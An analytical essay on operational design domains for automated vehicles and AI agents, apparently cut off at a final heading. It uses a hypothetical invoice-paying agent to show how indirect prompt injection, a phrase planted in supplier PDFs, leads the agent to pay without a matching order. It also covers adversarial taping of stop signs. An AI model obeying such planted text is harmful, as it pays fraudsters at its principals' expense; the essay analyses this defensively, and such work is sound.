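# Operational Design Domains in Adversarial Environments, from Vehicles to AI Agents

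## What an operational design domain is and what it takes for granted

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated system is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. The term comes from self-driving vehicles, where the conditions include road type, weather, light and speed. A car whose domain is dry motorways in daylight may drive itself in those conditions, but must hand over to a person or stop in any others. Regulators ask manufacturers to name the domain, engineers plan their tests around it, and some safety researchers, including Heidy Khlaaf, have proposed domains for AI systems outside driving.

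Most later documents take their definition of an operational design domain from *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy by the engineering association SAE International that also sets out Levels 0 to 5 of driving automation. *J3016* defines the domain as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system or one of its features is specifically designed, including "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it more briefly in clause 3.21 of ISO 21448 as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function".

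One note to that clause equates "designed" with "specified". A domain is therefore what the maker wrote down, which may differ from what the system can do. A car may cope well outside its domain or fail inside it. Under the notes, conditions can be spatial, temporal, intrinsic or environmental, and the domain also includes the state of the system itself, including its speed, its computing capabilities and the capabilities of its sensors.

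A listed attribute is a condition that the domain names, together with its permitted values. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a small example with three: the road type is motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed stays below 60 km/h. Each is a statement that is true or false at a given time and place. Under J3016, a feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion, so if S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three statements, the car is inside its domain exactly when S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ is true. ASAM, an association that writes data standards for vehicle development, compares the domain to a database query that returns every included situation and no others. The boundary is binary, so fuzzy cases have to be classed as inside or outside. ASAM (2025) has since released OpenODD 1.0.0, a machine-readable format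 for domains.

Real domains are longer than Shakeri's, though in their public form not by much. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes the ones it has approved, and California DMV (2026) lists these conditions for the Mercedes-Benz system, which drives by itself while a person sits ready to take over:

| Listed attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Location | Freeways and highways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego; Interstate 5; Interstate 15 between the Los Angeles area and Nevada |
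| Time of day | Daytime |
| Weather | "Sufficient" conditions, excluding flooded highways, heavy smoke, heavy dust, heavy fog and snowstorms |
| Speed | 40 mph |

Location and speed are easy to check. The weather row is weaker, because engineers could disagree about what is sufficient. When it first approved the system, California DMV (2023) also explicitly excluded heavy rain and construction zones. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, calls for objective boundaries. If a system can handle only light rain, its domain should specify under 2.5 mm of rain per hour. Attributes may also depend on each other, so that the top speed is 70 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h in rain. A boundary can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

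ISO 34503 states that no practical operational design domain will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place where the vehicle will drive. ASAM offers a default for conditions that the domain's author does not mention. A permissive domain allows them, and a restrictive domain forbids them. The restrictive default is safer, but both defaults apply only to attributes in the taxonomy the author works from, so neither covers a condition that the taxonomy leaves out.

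### What the domain does in a safety argument

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It has become the normal way to get a driverless vehicle approved. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The University of York's guidance *Defining the operating environment* divides the part of the safety case that concerns the domain into three claims: that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state.

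For the first claim, the domain limits what the maker must test. The maker of a car that never drives at night needs no evidence about night driving. Under ISO 34503, test engineers derive their scenarios from the domain and run them inside it, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not start. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets the state's deployment rules, requires most manufacturers to drive at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. Makers of heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one.

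If the evidence is insufficient, York advises restricting the conditions further. Shrinking the domain is itself a long-standing safety measure. J3016 notes that Level 4 vehicles, which need no human supervision, have existed for decades as airport shuttles. Their domain is a fixed course behind physical barriers that keep everything else out.

The domain is also an instruction to whoever operates the system. ISO 21448 treats a driver who switches the system on outside the domain in the user manual as misusing it, even if the car has no mechanism to prevent this. Mercedes-Benz owners in California must watch a video about the system's capabilities before the company will activate it. California's *Order to Adopt* also requires the manufacturer to certify that it designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain it has named.

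The fallback is what a system does when it leaves its domain or fails. It stops, hands over control or reduces its actions. In J3016, a Level 3 car asks the person in the driver's seat to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds while that person responds. A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, perhaps on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. The system determines when to start the fallback by comparing the conditions it perceives with those in its domain. Under ISO 34503, it should also forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act.

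The standards differ slightly on when a car has left its domain. J3016 does not necessarily count a brief lapse, such as a short stretch of faded lane markings, and leaves it to the driving system to determine when a change in conditions calls for the fallback. Under ASAM's definition, a vehicle exits as soon as real-world conditions fall outside the domain. The stricter definition is more useful for judging a domain because it separates whether the vehicle has left from whether the system has detected it. A system therefore exits its domain when it enters conditions it was not designed for, whether or not anyone notices, and a fallback that depends on detection does not address unnoticed exits.

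### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and attacks

The automotive industry divides the causes of harm among separate standards, and their vocabulary is needed throughout.

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller resetting at speed. The central method in its standard, ISO 26262, is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers rate each hazard by severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how well the people involved could avert the harm).

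Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour, and a triggering condition is the condition that activates it. In an example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, even though no part has broken. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle on that stretch of road.

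Cybersecurity engineering protects a vehicle's electronics, software and communications from attackers. Its standard is ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 excludes attacks on security vulnerabilities from its own scope and assigns them to ISO/SAE 21434. Cybersecurity engineers use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to rate attacks by feasibility and impact.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps by reading information, choosing actions and using tools such as an email account, a database or a payment service. It is now usually built around a large language model. Its environment consists largely of text and files, most of which other people wrote.

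In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read during its task, such as a web page or an attached document. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and may follow a sentence in the material as if the user had written it. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself.

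### An agent that pays invoices

Consider a company that gives its routine bills to an agent. Every day the agent reads 1,000 invoices that suppliers have sent by email. It looks for the purchase order behind each one, which is the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price. If the two match and the amount is no more than $500, the agent pays. An engineer who learned the trade on vehicles might write its domain like this:

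| Listed attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Inbox | The company's accounts-payable address only |
| Language | English |
| File format | PDF attachment |
| Amount | Up to $500 per invoice |
| Tools | Read the inbox, search purchase orders, make a payment |
| Hours | Monday to Friday, 08:00 to 18:00 |

The kinds of condition in ISO 21448 apply to the agent with little change. The inbox specifies where the agent works, and the hours specify when it works. The tools are conditions of the agent itself, as sensors are for a car, while the language, format and amount describe the invoices it receives. The domain is restrictive, so an invoice in German or a bill for $620 falls outside it. The fallback is to pay nothing and pass the invoice to a clerk.

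It also serves the same purpose in a safety argument. The company tests the agent on English PDF invoices for small sums and can skip spreadsheets and French. Staff know not to connect the agent to the sales inbox. The domain is respectable by the standards of road vehicles. Simple software can check five of the six rows exactly and the language row almost exactly, whereas no one can check for "sufficient" weather that precisely.

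### The nonadversarial assumption

Both tables depend on the nonadversarial assumption, though neither lists it. This is the assumption that nobody who wants the system to fail chooses the conditions it encounters.

This allows for very bad conditions. Rain may be severe enough to blind a camera, but it falls the same way whatever the camera's weaknesses. This also allows for careless people, such as drivers who cut in and pedestrians who step out without looking. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers are expected to deal with misuse they can reasonably foresee, but the standard's definition of misuse excludes use of the system "with the intention to cause harm". Someone who writes a malicious email has that intention, and can try different wordings, keep whichever one works, and send it as often as is worthwhile.

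Let *c* be a condition inside the domain, *p(c)* how often the system meets it, and *h(c)* the harm that follows when it does. The expected harm is the sum of *p(c)* × *h(c)* over all such conditions. Under the nonadversarial assumption, conditions arise from weather, traffic and ordinary suppliers, and nobody adjusts *p* in response to *h*. A weakness that only rare conditions expose therefore adds little to the sum. An opponent raises *p* where *h* is large. If the opponent had full knowledge and could choose conditions freely, the figure to worry about would be the largest *h(c)* in the domain instead of the average.

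Suppose one invoice in 100,000 happens to contain a phrase that leads the agent to pay without a matching purchase order. With honest suppliers and 1,000 invoices a day, this happens about once every hundred days and costs at most $500 each time, which many finance departments would accept. Now suppose a fraudster discovers the phrase and puts it into twenty invoices in one morning, each for $500, in English, as a PDF, to the right address. The company can lose up to $10,000 that morning, although the agent and its domain are unchanged, because the fraudster chose how often the phrase appears.

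That choice also affects how well past measurements predict future conditions. Rainfall has a long record, and last decade's storms are a fair guide to next year's. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal, given a stated number of attempts. This rate covers only the attacks that someone tried, so it may be a poor guide to an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence.

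How far the assumption fails depends on the agent's attacker-writable channels, which are inputs whose content an outsider can create or alter. The inbox is one, as is every PDF that arrives in it. The company's purchase orders are probably not, provided that only its own staff can edit them, and the clock that enforces the working hours is not. An airport shuttle has barriers along its course, but the agent's domain has no equivalent for the inbox. Its first row confines the agent to a single address, but no row restricts who may write to that address or what they may put in the PDFs they send.

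## Finding the steps in a safety argument that fail against an opponent

A safety argument built on a domain omits whatever the domain omits. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe writing a domain as an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one, under assumptions that are "(hopefully)" explicit. They add that some risk always remains because those assumptions may be wrong. Anyone judging the argument for the invoice agent therefore has to find the steps that rely on the nonadversarial assumption.

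A reader can do this with a pencil. Write out each claim and the evidence for it. Wherever the evidence is a frequency, a test result or a record of past behaviour, ask whether an outsider who had learned how the system fails could change it. If so, mark the step with the kind of evidence that would give way:

- *Exposure*: how often the system meets a given condition.
- *Sampling*: results from ordinary use, taken to represent all use.
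- *Independence*: two safeguards seldom fail on the same case.
- *Stability*: what held during testing still holds now.

The reviewer then names the attacker-writable channel through which the outsider would make the change, and removes the mark if there is none. The step about the agent's working hours loses its mark because those hours depend on a clock that no supplier can reach. A step that keeps its mark may still be true of ordinary use, and it can stay in the argument as a claim limited to that.

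### Marking a published argument

*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) suits this exercise because its claims are explicit. The argument starts with a budget for how often incidents of each severity may happen. The vehicle models its situation, estimates how likely each kind of accident is, and restricts its driving to stay within the budget. The estimates use exposure models, which give the frequency of events such as an animal running into the road. The operational design domain confines the vehicle to places where those models are valid.

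| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The list of possible losses is complete | A catch-all category for "other" losses | None |
| The vehicle's model of its situation is accurate, and so are its stated uncertainties | Simulation, recorded driving, performance statistics | Sampling |
| The estimated accident probabilities are correct | Exposure models and crash statistics | Exposure |
| A second component rejects unsafe plans (an optional design) | The two components fail on different cases | Independence |
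| The models remain valid within the domain | Data collected continuously from the fleet | Stability |
| The vehicle stays inside its domain | Triggers that detect an approaching exit | Depends on the method |

The first claim still holds against an opponent because it classifies losses by their outcome. A collision counts as a loss even if somebody caused it on purpose. For the invoice agent, "money paid that the company did not owe" covers both fraud and error.

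The exposure row is the most instructive. Gyllenhammar and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can miss rare events, and part of their remedy is to use exposure models. Engineers can collect the data for these models "independently of the ADS realisation", meaning without regard to how the particular driving system works. This independence is useful for animals because deer run out in front of one manufacturer's cars as often as another's, so records from human drivers apply to a vehicle that does not exist yet. But it makes the data unreliable against an opponent. A fraudster has no reason to send the magic phrase to a company whose clerks read every invoice. The phrase becomes common only once there is an agent that fails on it, and data gathered without reference to the agent cannot include that increase.

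### What 30,000 clean invoices show

Suppose the company tries its agent on six weeks of ordinary invoices, 30,000 in all, and a clerk who checks every payment finds no errors. If each invoice independently has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately −ln(0.05)/30,000, or about one failure in 10,000 invoices. At 1,000 invoices a day, the company can expect at most 0.1 failures a day, costing up to $50.

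That bound is sound for ordinary post, but it does not rule out a serious weakness triggered by a rare phrase. A phrase that occurs in one honest invoice in 100,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30,000.

If a fraudster sends twenty crafted invoices a day and each succeeds 30% of the time, the expected number of failures is 6 a day, sixty times the bound, at a cost of up to $3,000. The test was run properly, but on a different mixture of invoices from the one the agent now receives.

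Let *q* be the share of incoming invoices that the attacker wrote, *p* the failure rate on ordinary invoices and *s* the success rate of crafted ones. The overall failure rate is

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qs*.

With twenty crafted invoices in every 1,000, *q* is 0.02. With *p* at its upper bound, the rate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.3, or about 6.1 failures a day. During the test *q* was zero, so the test measured *p* and gave no information about *s*. Extending the test to a million clean invoices would lower the bound on *p* to three in a million, but the total would drop only from 6.1 failures a day to 6.0.

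The attacker chooses *q*, and crafted invoices double the ordinary bound once *q* reaches roughly *p*/*s*, or 0.00033, which is only one crafted invoice every three days. A fraudster may well prefer to stay near that level, since many strange invoices would attract attention. The attacker can also partly control *s* by rewording the invoice, so an attack success rate that testers measured beforehand may be too low.

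### Two checks that miss the same invoice

A natural response is to add a second check, so that a bad invoice has to get past both. If each check misses 1% of bad invoices, the two together miss 0.01% only if their misses are independent.

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the checks' misses are independent. In general, the joint miss rate is 1% times the chance that the second check misses a bad invoice that the first has missed. That chance can be as high as 100%, so the pair may miss up to 1% of bad invoices, a hundred times the figure from multiplying. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the pair misses about 0.5%. Misses can be correlated even without an attacker, for instance when both checks are less accurate on poor scans.

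An opponent creates a further problem even when the checks are independent. Suppose 100 of a million possible fraudulent invoices get past both checks. The joint miss rate, averaged over the million, is the promised 0.01%. But a fraudster who finds one of those 100 can send it every day, and it will get through every time if the checks always treat the same invoice the same way.

If the first and second checks are both language models reading the same PDF, one sentence in it may cause both to fail. Software that only looks up the purchase order number in the company's own records is a better second check because it does not interpret the sentence, so the sentence cannot affect its result.

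### How long a clean record lasts

Gyllenhammar and colleagues expect the world to change, so they feed data from the fleet back into the models. These updates follow the development cycle, with no real-time check. Traffic habits probably change slowly enough for this. But if the invoice agent's makers updated it every twenty working days, the fraudster who succeeds six times a day would collect 120 payments, worth up to $60,000, before the next version arrived.

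*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gives an older example from computer security. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could put somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing. Honest withdrawals would never have exposed the flaw, however many there were, because honest customers don't change the account numbers on their cards.

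The same paper is about security protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to prove their identity. These exchanges are often only two to five messages long, yet nobody noticed a serious error in one protocol for twelve years, or in another, which Needham had co-designed, for seventeen. A protocol that has gone years without a known error may have done so only because nobody has looked in the right place. Anderson and Needham recommend that designers state their starting assumptions explicitly, which is also the purpose of the pencil marks.

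### Four ways of staying inside the domain

The last row of the table depends on how the system keeps to its domain. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose four generic strategies for this in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*. FFI's *ESPLANADE Public Report* (2020), from the Swedish research project behind the paper, summarises them: the maker can guarantee a condition in the definition of the feature, check it when the system accepts a mission, define it statically, or have the system measure it as it runs.

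FFI gives a top speed of 60 km/h as an example of a condition the maker can guarantee. The vehicle doesn't have to detect whether the condition holds, because it cannot go faster. The invoice agent's $500 limit is also such a condition if the payment software enforces it, because text in a PDF then cannot raise it. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the company cannot guarantee it, because an injected sentence may override it. Even an enforced limit guarantees only the size of each payment, so the agent could make twenty payments of $500 without exceeding it.

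When a truck driver wants to hand over control on a motorway, it works for the system to check the conditions once, at the start, and accept or refuse. The invoice agent could likewise check each invoice's file type and language before opening it. But an opponent who knows the checks can easily satisfy them by sending an English PDF. An opponent can also wait until the check is over. If the agent were allowed to follow links, an invoice could link to a web page that the opponent changes after the agent has accepted the job.

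Designers settle a statically defined condition in advance. For a vehicle it might be a set of roads on a map, and for the agent a list of approved suppliers. Such a condition is fairly robust if outsiders cannot edit it. The mark to apply is stability, because the list describes suppliers as they were when somebody approved them, and a supplier stays on it even after a criminal takes over its mailbox.

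Run-time measurement, which vehicles need for weather, is the most exposed of the four. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers automated trucks whose domain excludes heavy snowfall. Its safety argument requires the truck to classify the value of each condition correctly and then to conclude from those values that it has left the domain. The paper treats exits as inevitable in an open environment and acknowledges that the truck might fail to recognise weather it cannot tolerate. When an agent measures the language or format of an invoice, the data come from the sender, who, unlike the weather, can try variations until the measurement gives the desired answer.

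Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2025) also accept that some exits will go undetected. They call this a residual risk that will always be present but should decrease as evidence from operation accumulates. That decrease is plausible for roads. For an agent, more evidence from ordinary invoices reduces the uncertainty about ordinary invoices but not the risk from the fraudster.

### Malicious people on the vehicle engineers' lists

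Vehicle engineers do consider bad intentions. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, list factors they have found relevant when validating autonomous vehicles. The objects a vehicle must recognise include people, whose possible behaviours include "malicious behaviors". The events include attacks on the vehicle, attempted carjacking and defiant jaywalking. The fault responses include withstanding an attack through the vehicle's own systems, compromised infrastructure or other compromised vehicles.

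These entries require a team to consider that an attacker may be present, but not how attackers adapt to the vehicle. The lists also call for the expected distribution of conditions in the domain, including rare ones that are in scope, and suggest that predicting other road users' behavior might involve a probability distribution. A carjacker fits into that scheme as a rare type of pedestrian. But if carjackers learn that the vehicle always stops for a person standing in front of it, more of them will stand in front of it, and the engineers' distribution will be out of date.

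Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations of conditions as "unlikely", because in a large fleet unlikely things happen frequently to some vehicle. This warning is about the number of vehicles, and it holds even if the chance for each one never changes. The item on their lists that comes closest to covering adaptation is about how the makers will update the system to correct security defects, which at least allows for new ones. They also call the lists almost certainly incomplete, so we should not read much into the absence of a more direct item.

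A team can include hostile people in its scenarios and still make the nonadversarial assumption, if it supposes that how often they appear doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses.

### Whether an attack has a probability

If the company knew *q*, it could put it in the formula and proceed as before. Security engineers have long been wary of treating opponents this way. Anderson and Needham contrasted "Murphy's" computer, which goes wrong by accident, with "Satan's", which gives wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, took up the phrase and stressed that the adversary tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time "again and again". Neither text covers whether a defender can estimate the probability of an attack, which analysts of terrorism risk argued about.

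Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended a formula in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. The invoice example uses the same formula, where *q* is the probability of an attack, *s* is the probability that it succeeds, and $500 is the consequence. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, and saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards. The position is defensible, because a person who does not know what an attacker will do can still judge some attacks more likely than others, intelligence agencies collect information about this, and a government has to divide its budget somehow.

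Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the difference is fundamental, because an attacker can use both information the defender lacks and the defender's own estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two because they are well defended and the bottom two because they are too hard. The two attacks the experts called most likely then have a probability of zero.

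In their second case, which does not need a leak, an attacker is choosing between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded with no defence in place. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these odds, B is the better choice, so the defender should protect heavily against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it will not, heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 576,000. The 60% estimate was correct, but it was a mistake to assume that the attacker would act on it without learning more.

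Past data can mislead as well. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. The attacker knows something the totals conceal, which is that skilled teams carried out most of the A attacks and unskilled teams nearly all of the B attacks:

| Team | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
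|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Unskilled | 5% | 10% |
| All attacks | 46% | 11% |

Type B is easier for both kinds of team, so a defender who pushes attackers from A to B roughly doubles each team's success rate. A company's log of attempted invoice frauds could be misleading in the same way if it mixes clumsy mass mailings with a few careful attacks.

Ezell and Collins replied in a letter, which Brown and Cox (2011) quote and rebut in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account, and objected that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox responded that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Ezell and Collins also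 cited a crisis-forecasting system with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model that largely assumed recent events would continue could come close to those figures while missing every new outbreak of conflict. Likewise, a forecast that tomorrow's *q* will equal today's would do well on every day except the first day of an attack.

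Brown and Cox make the stronger logical argument, because their counterexamples refute the claim that opponents raise no special difficulty. But the examples are invented, so they don't show how often real estimates go wrong. Brown and Cox grant that the conventional advice on plans A and B would be right if the attacker's research could not change which plan looks better. The letter's complaint about scale is also partly justified, since a counterexample to one method is no evidence that another works.

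They propose that the defender identify the range of probabilities that the attacker's possible knowledge allows, rather than a single probability, and pick the action whose worst expected loss over that range is smallest. Suppose the invoice company can afford one of two measures. It can improve the agent so that *s* falls from 30% to 15%, or limit the agent to ten payments a day to bank accounts the company has never paid before. Assume the fraudster always needs a new account.

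| Crafted invoices a day | Failures with neither measure | With *s* halved | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 200 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

A company that is confident it will face twenty crafted invoices a day should improve the agent. One that cannot rule out any number below 200 should choose the limit and accept that some honest new suppliers will wait longer to be paid. Someone still has to set an upper bound on *q*, but a bound is easier to defend than a forecast because the company can enforce it by capping how many invoices the agent accepts in a day.

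## Deciding whether a deliberate disturbance belongs to safety or to security

The invoice company can choose between its two measures in a single meeting. A car maker normally splits such decisions between a team that follows the safety standards and a team that follows the security standard, so it must first decide which team handles a given disturbance. This matters because the safety team will ask how often the disturbance occurs, while the security team will ask how easily somebody could cause it.

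### What ISO 21448 covers and excludes

The scope clause of ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats", which the standard's list of terms does not define. The clause also excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A likely example is a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to silence a hands-off alarm. The exclusion was narrower in the standard's withdrawn predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), where feature abuse meant an intentional alteration to the system's operation. Neither version fits well when somebody tampers with an object outside the car, because that person neither alters nor uses the system.

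The introduction to ISO 21448 contains a table that assigns the causes of hazardous events to standards. In shortened form:

| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| The vehicle's surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure, weather and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |
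| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448 and others |
| An attack that exploits the vehicle's security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |

These categories overlap because the row on surroundings lists physical sources, while the last row describes a person's intent. A road sign is still passive infrastructure after someone defaces it, and interference reaches a radar the same way whether it comes from a faulty transmitter or a jammer. A tampered sign therefore matches both rows, and only the scope clause determines which row applies.

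Keeping attackers out of ISO 21448 makes practical sense because its method suits them badly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a process in which engineers reduce the "unknown hazardous" scenarios until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable, presuming that they can write a complete enough specification before release. An attacker searches among the same unknown scenarios and has good reason to hide what they find.

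### How ISO/SAE 21434 handles an attack

The security standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), starts from an item, a component or set of components that implements a function of the vehicle, such as braking. An asset is anything about the item that has value and properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat scenario is something that could compromise such a property and lead to a damage scenario that affects a road user. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that would bring about the threat scenario.

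TARA, the security team's method of rating attacks, puts these terms to work. If the item is a car's sign recognition, the analysis could go like this:

1. The team identifies the asset, here the list of signs that the camera software reports, and the property to protect, which is its integrity.
2. It describes the threat scenario, in which somebody alters a stop sign so that the list is wrong. In the damage scenario, the car enters the junction and hits a cyclist.
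3. It rates the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible.
4. It traces attack paths. One path is to obtain similar software, try out patterns of tape until one works, and then put that pattern on a sign.
5. It rates how feasible each path is.
6. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk level.
7. It decides whether to reduce the risk, avoid it, share it or accept it.

According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the impact criteria derive from ISO 26262, and the standard prescribes no specific technical methods and has no requirements exclusively for autonomous vehicles. The team itself therefore has to think of the tape.

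Whether the standard covers tape on a stop sign may depend on how a team reads its scope. The scope includes the vehicle's own electrical and electronic systems, with their components and interfaces. A team may consider systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but they are out of scope. The stop sign is outside the vehicle, but the tape defeats the camera and its software, which are inside. The standard also allows a team to write requirements on the operational environment, but a car maker could not enforce a requirement for clean road signs.

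### Exposure and feasibility

HARA, the safety team's method of rating hazards, looks similar on paper:

| | HARA | TARA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A function that goes wrong | An asset that somebody might compromise |
| Harm | Severity of injury | Impact on safety, finances, operation or privacy |
| Likelihood | Exposure | Attack feasibility |
| Chance to avert the harm | Controllability | No separate rating |
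| Result | An integrity level from A to D, and a safety goal | A risk level and a decision on treatment |

The important difference is in the likelihood row. In HARA, when severity and controllability are at their worst, reducing exposure by one class from the highest lowers the integrity level from D, the strictest, to C. But exposure depends on how common the situation is, not on what causes the failure. For a car that fails to stop at a junction, the situation is arriving at a junction with cross traffic. This happens on most urban trips, so the exposure rating is high whether snow or tape hides the sign.

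How often the cause occurs matters later, when the safety team has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 gives two examples of how to do that. The team can derive a tolerable rate from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or set a target of no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. Both rely on what happens in ordinary traffic. A reviewer would question the exposure data in the first and the sampling in the second.

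TARA has no term for how many people will try an attack. ISO/SAE defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out the actions on an attack path. In the notation of the invoice example, feasibility is closest to *s*, impact replaces the $500, and *q* does not appear. Nobody has to forecast an attacker's decisions, which avoids the question on which Ezell and Brown disagreed. The disadvantage is that a feasibility of "high" is not a rate, so an argument with a budget of so many accidents per hour, like the one from Gyllenhammar and colleagues, cannot use it.

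### One stop sign, three causes

A driverless car might run a stop sign because two pale patches across the lettering make its software classify the sign as an advertisement. Three different causes could produce identical camera images. Wet snow may have stuck to the sign, a teenager may have put up two strips of white tape as a joke, or somebody may have tested patterns on a copy of the software and then taped the sign to make the car run it.

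| Cause | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Covers it as weather | Does not apply |
| Prankster | Covers it as passive infrastructure | Probably does not apply |
| Attacker | Excludes it as a cybersecurity threat | Covers it, if the misreading is a vulnerability |

The snow is a clear triggering condition, and the software's poor reading of half-covered signs is the functional insufficiency. The prank is harder to classify. It is not misuse, which ISO 21448 defines as usage in a way the manufacturer did not intend, because the teenager is not using the car. But the sign is part of the vehicle's surroundings, and the taping is not an attack in the sense of ISO/SAE 21434 because it does not serve to compromise anything in a car. So the prank probably stays with the safety team, while the same tape put up by the attacker goes to the security team.

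Neither the car nor an engineer reading its log can tell whether snow or tape covered the sign. Somebody would have to go to the junction, and by then the snow may have melted. The remedies are also nearly the same in both cases. The makers could train the software on more partly covered signs, or give the car a map of stop sign locations. The map is the better second check against an attacker because tape on a sign cannot change it. The purchase order lookup has the same advantage.

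Intent does change how somebody, or something, selects the pattern. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the usual formula for an adversarial example, an input altered to make a neural network err. If *x*₀ is the clean image, the attacker may use any image *x* in the set

B(*x*₀) = {*x* : ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ₚ ≤ ε},

where ‖·‖ₚ measures how much the image has changed and ε is the largest change allowed. The attacker takes the image in that set that deceives the network most. Snow and the teenager also produce altered images, but without any regard to the network, so they hit on a deceptive pattern only by chance. The attacker can reuse one that works, as the fraudster does with the phrase.

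When estimating risk, the teenager's defacement of the sign belongs in the same category as the snow, even though it was deliberate, because a count of defaced signs on ordinary roads would be a fair guide to how often the car will encounter one.

That stops being true if the prank is aimed at the car. Suppose teenagers discover that tape makes driverless cars do something funny, and they film it and copy each other. They now choose the pattern for its effect, so the better it works, the more common it will become. They may intend no harm. In its general considerations, ISO/SAE describes the analysis as concerning adversarial actors "with malicious intent", although its definition of an attack requires only deliberate actions. A security team that followed the general description could leave these teenagers out, and a safety team could just about exclude them as feature abuse. A better rule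 for assigning a disturbance is to ask whether anyone chooses it for its effect on the system, because malice makes little difference to how often the car encounters the tape.

### Whether the standards leave a gap

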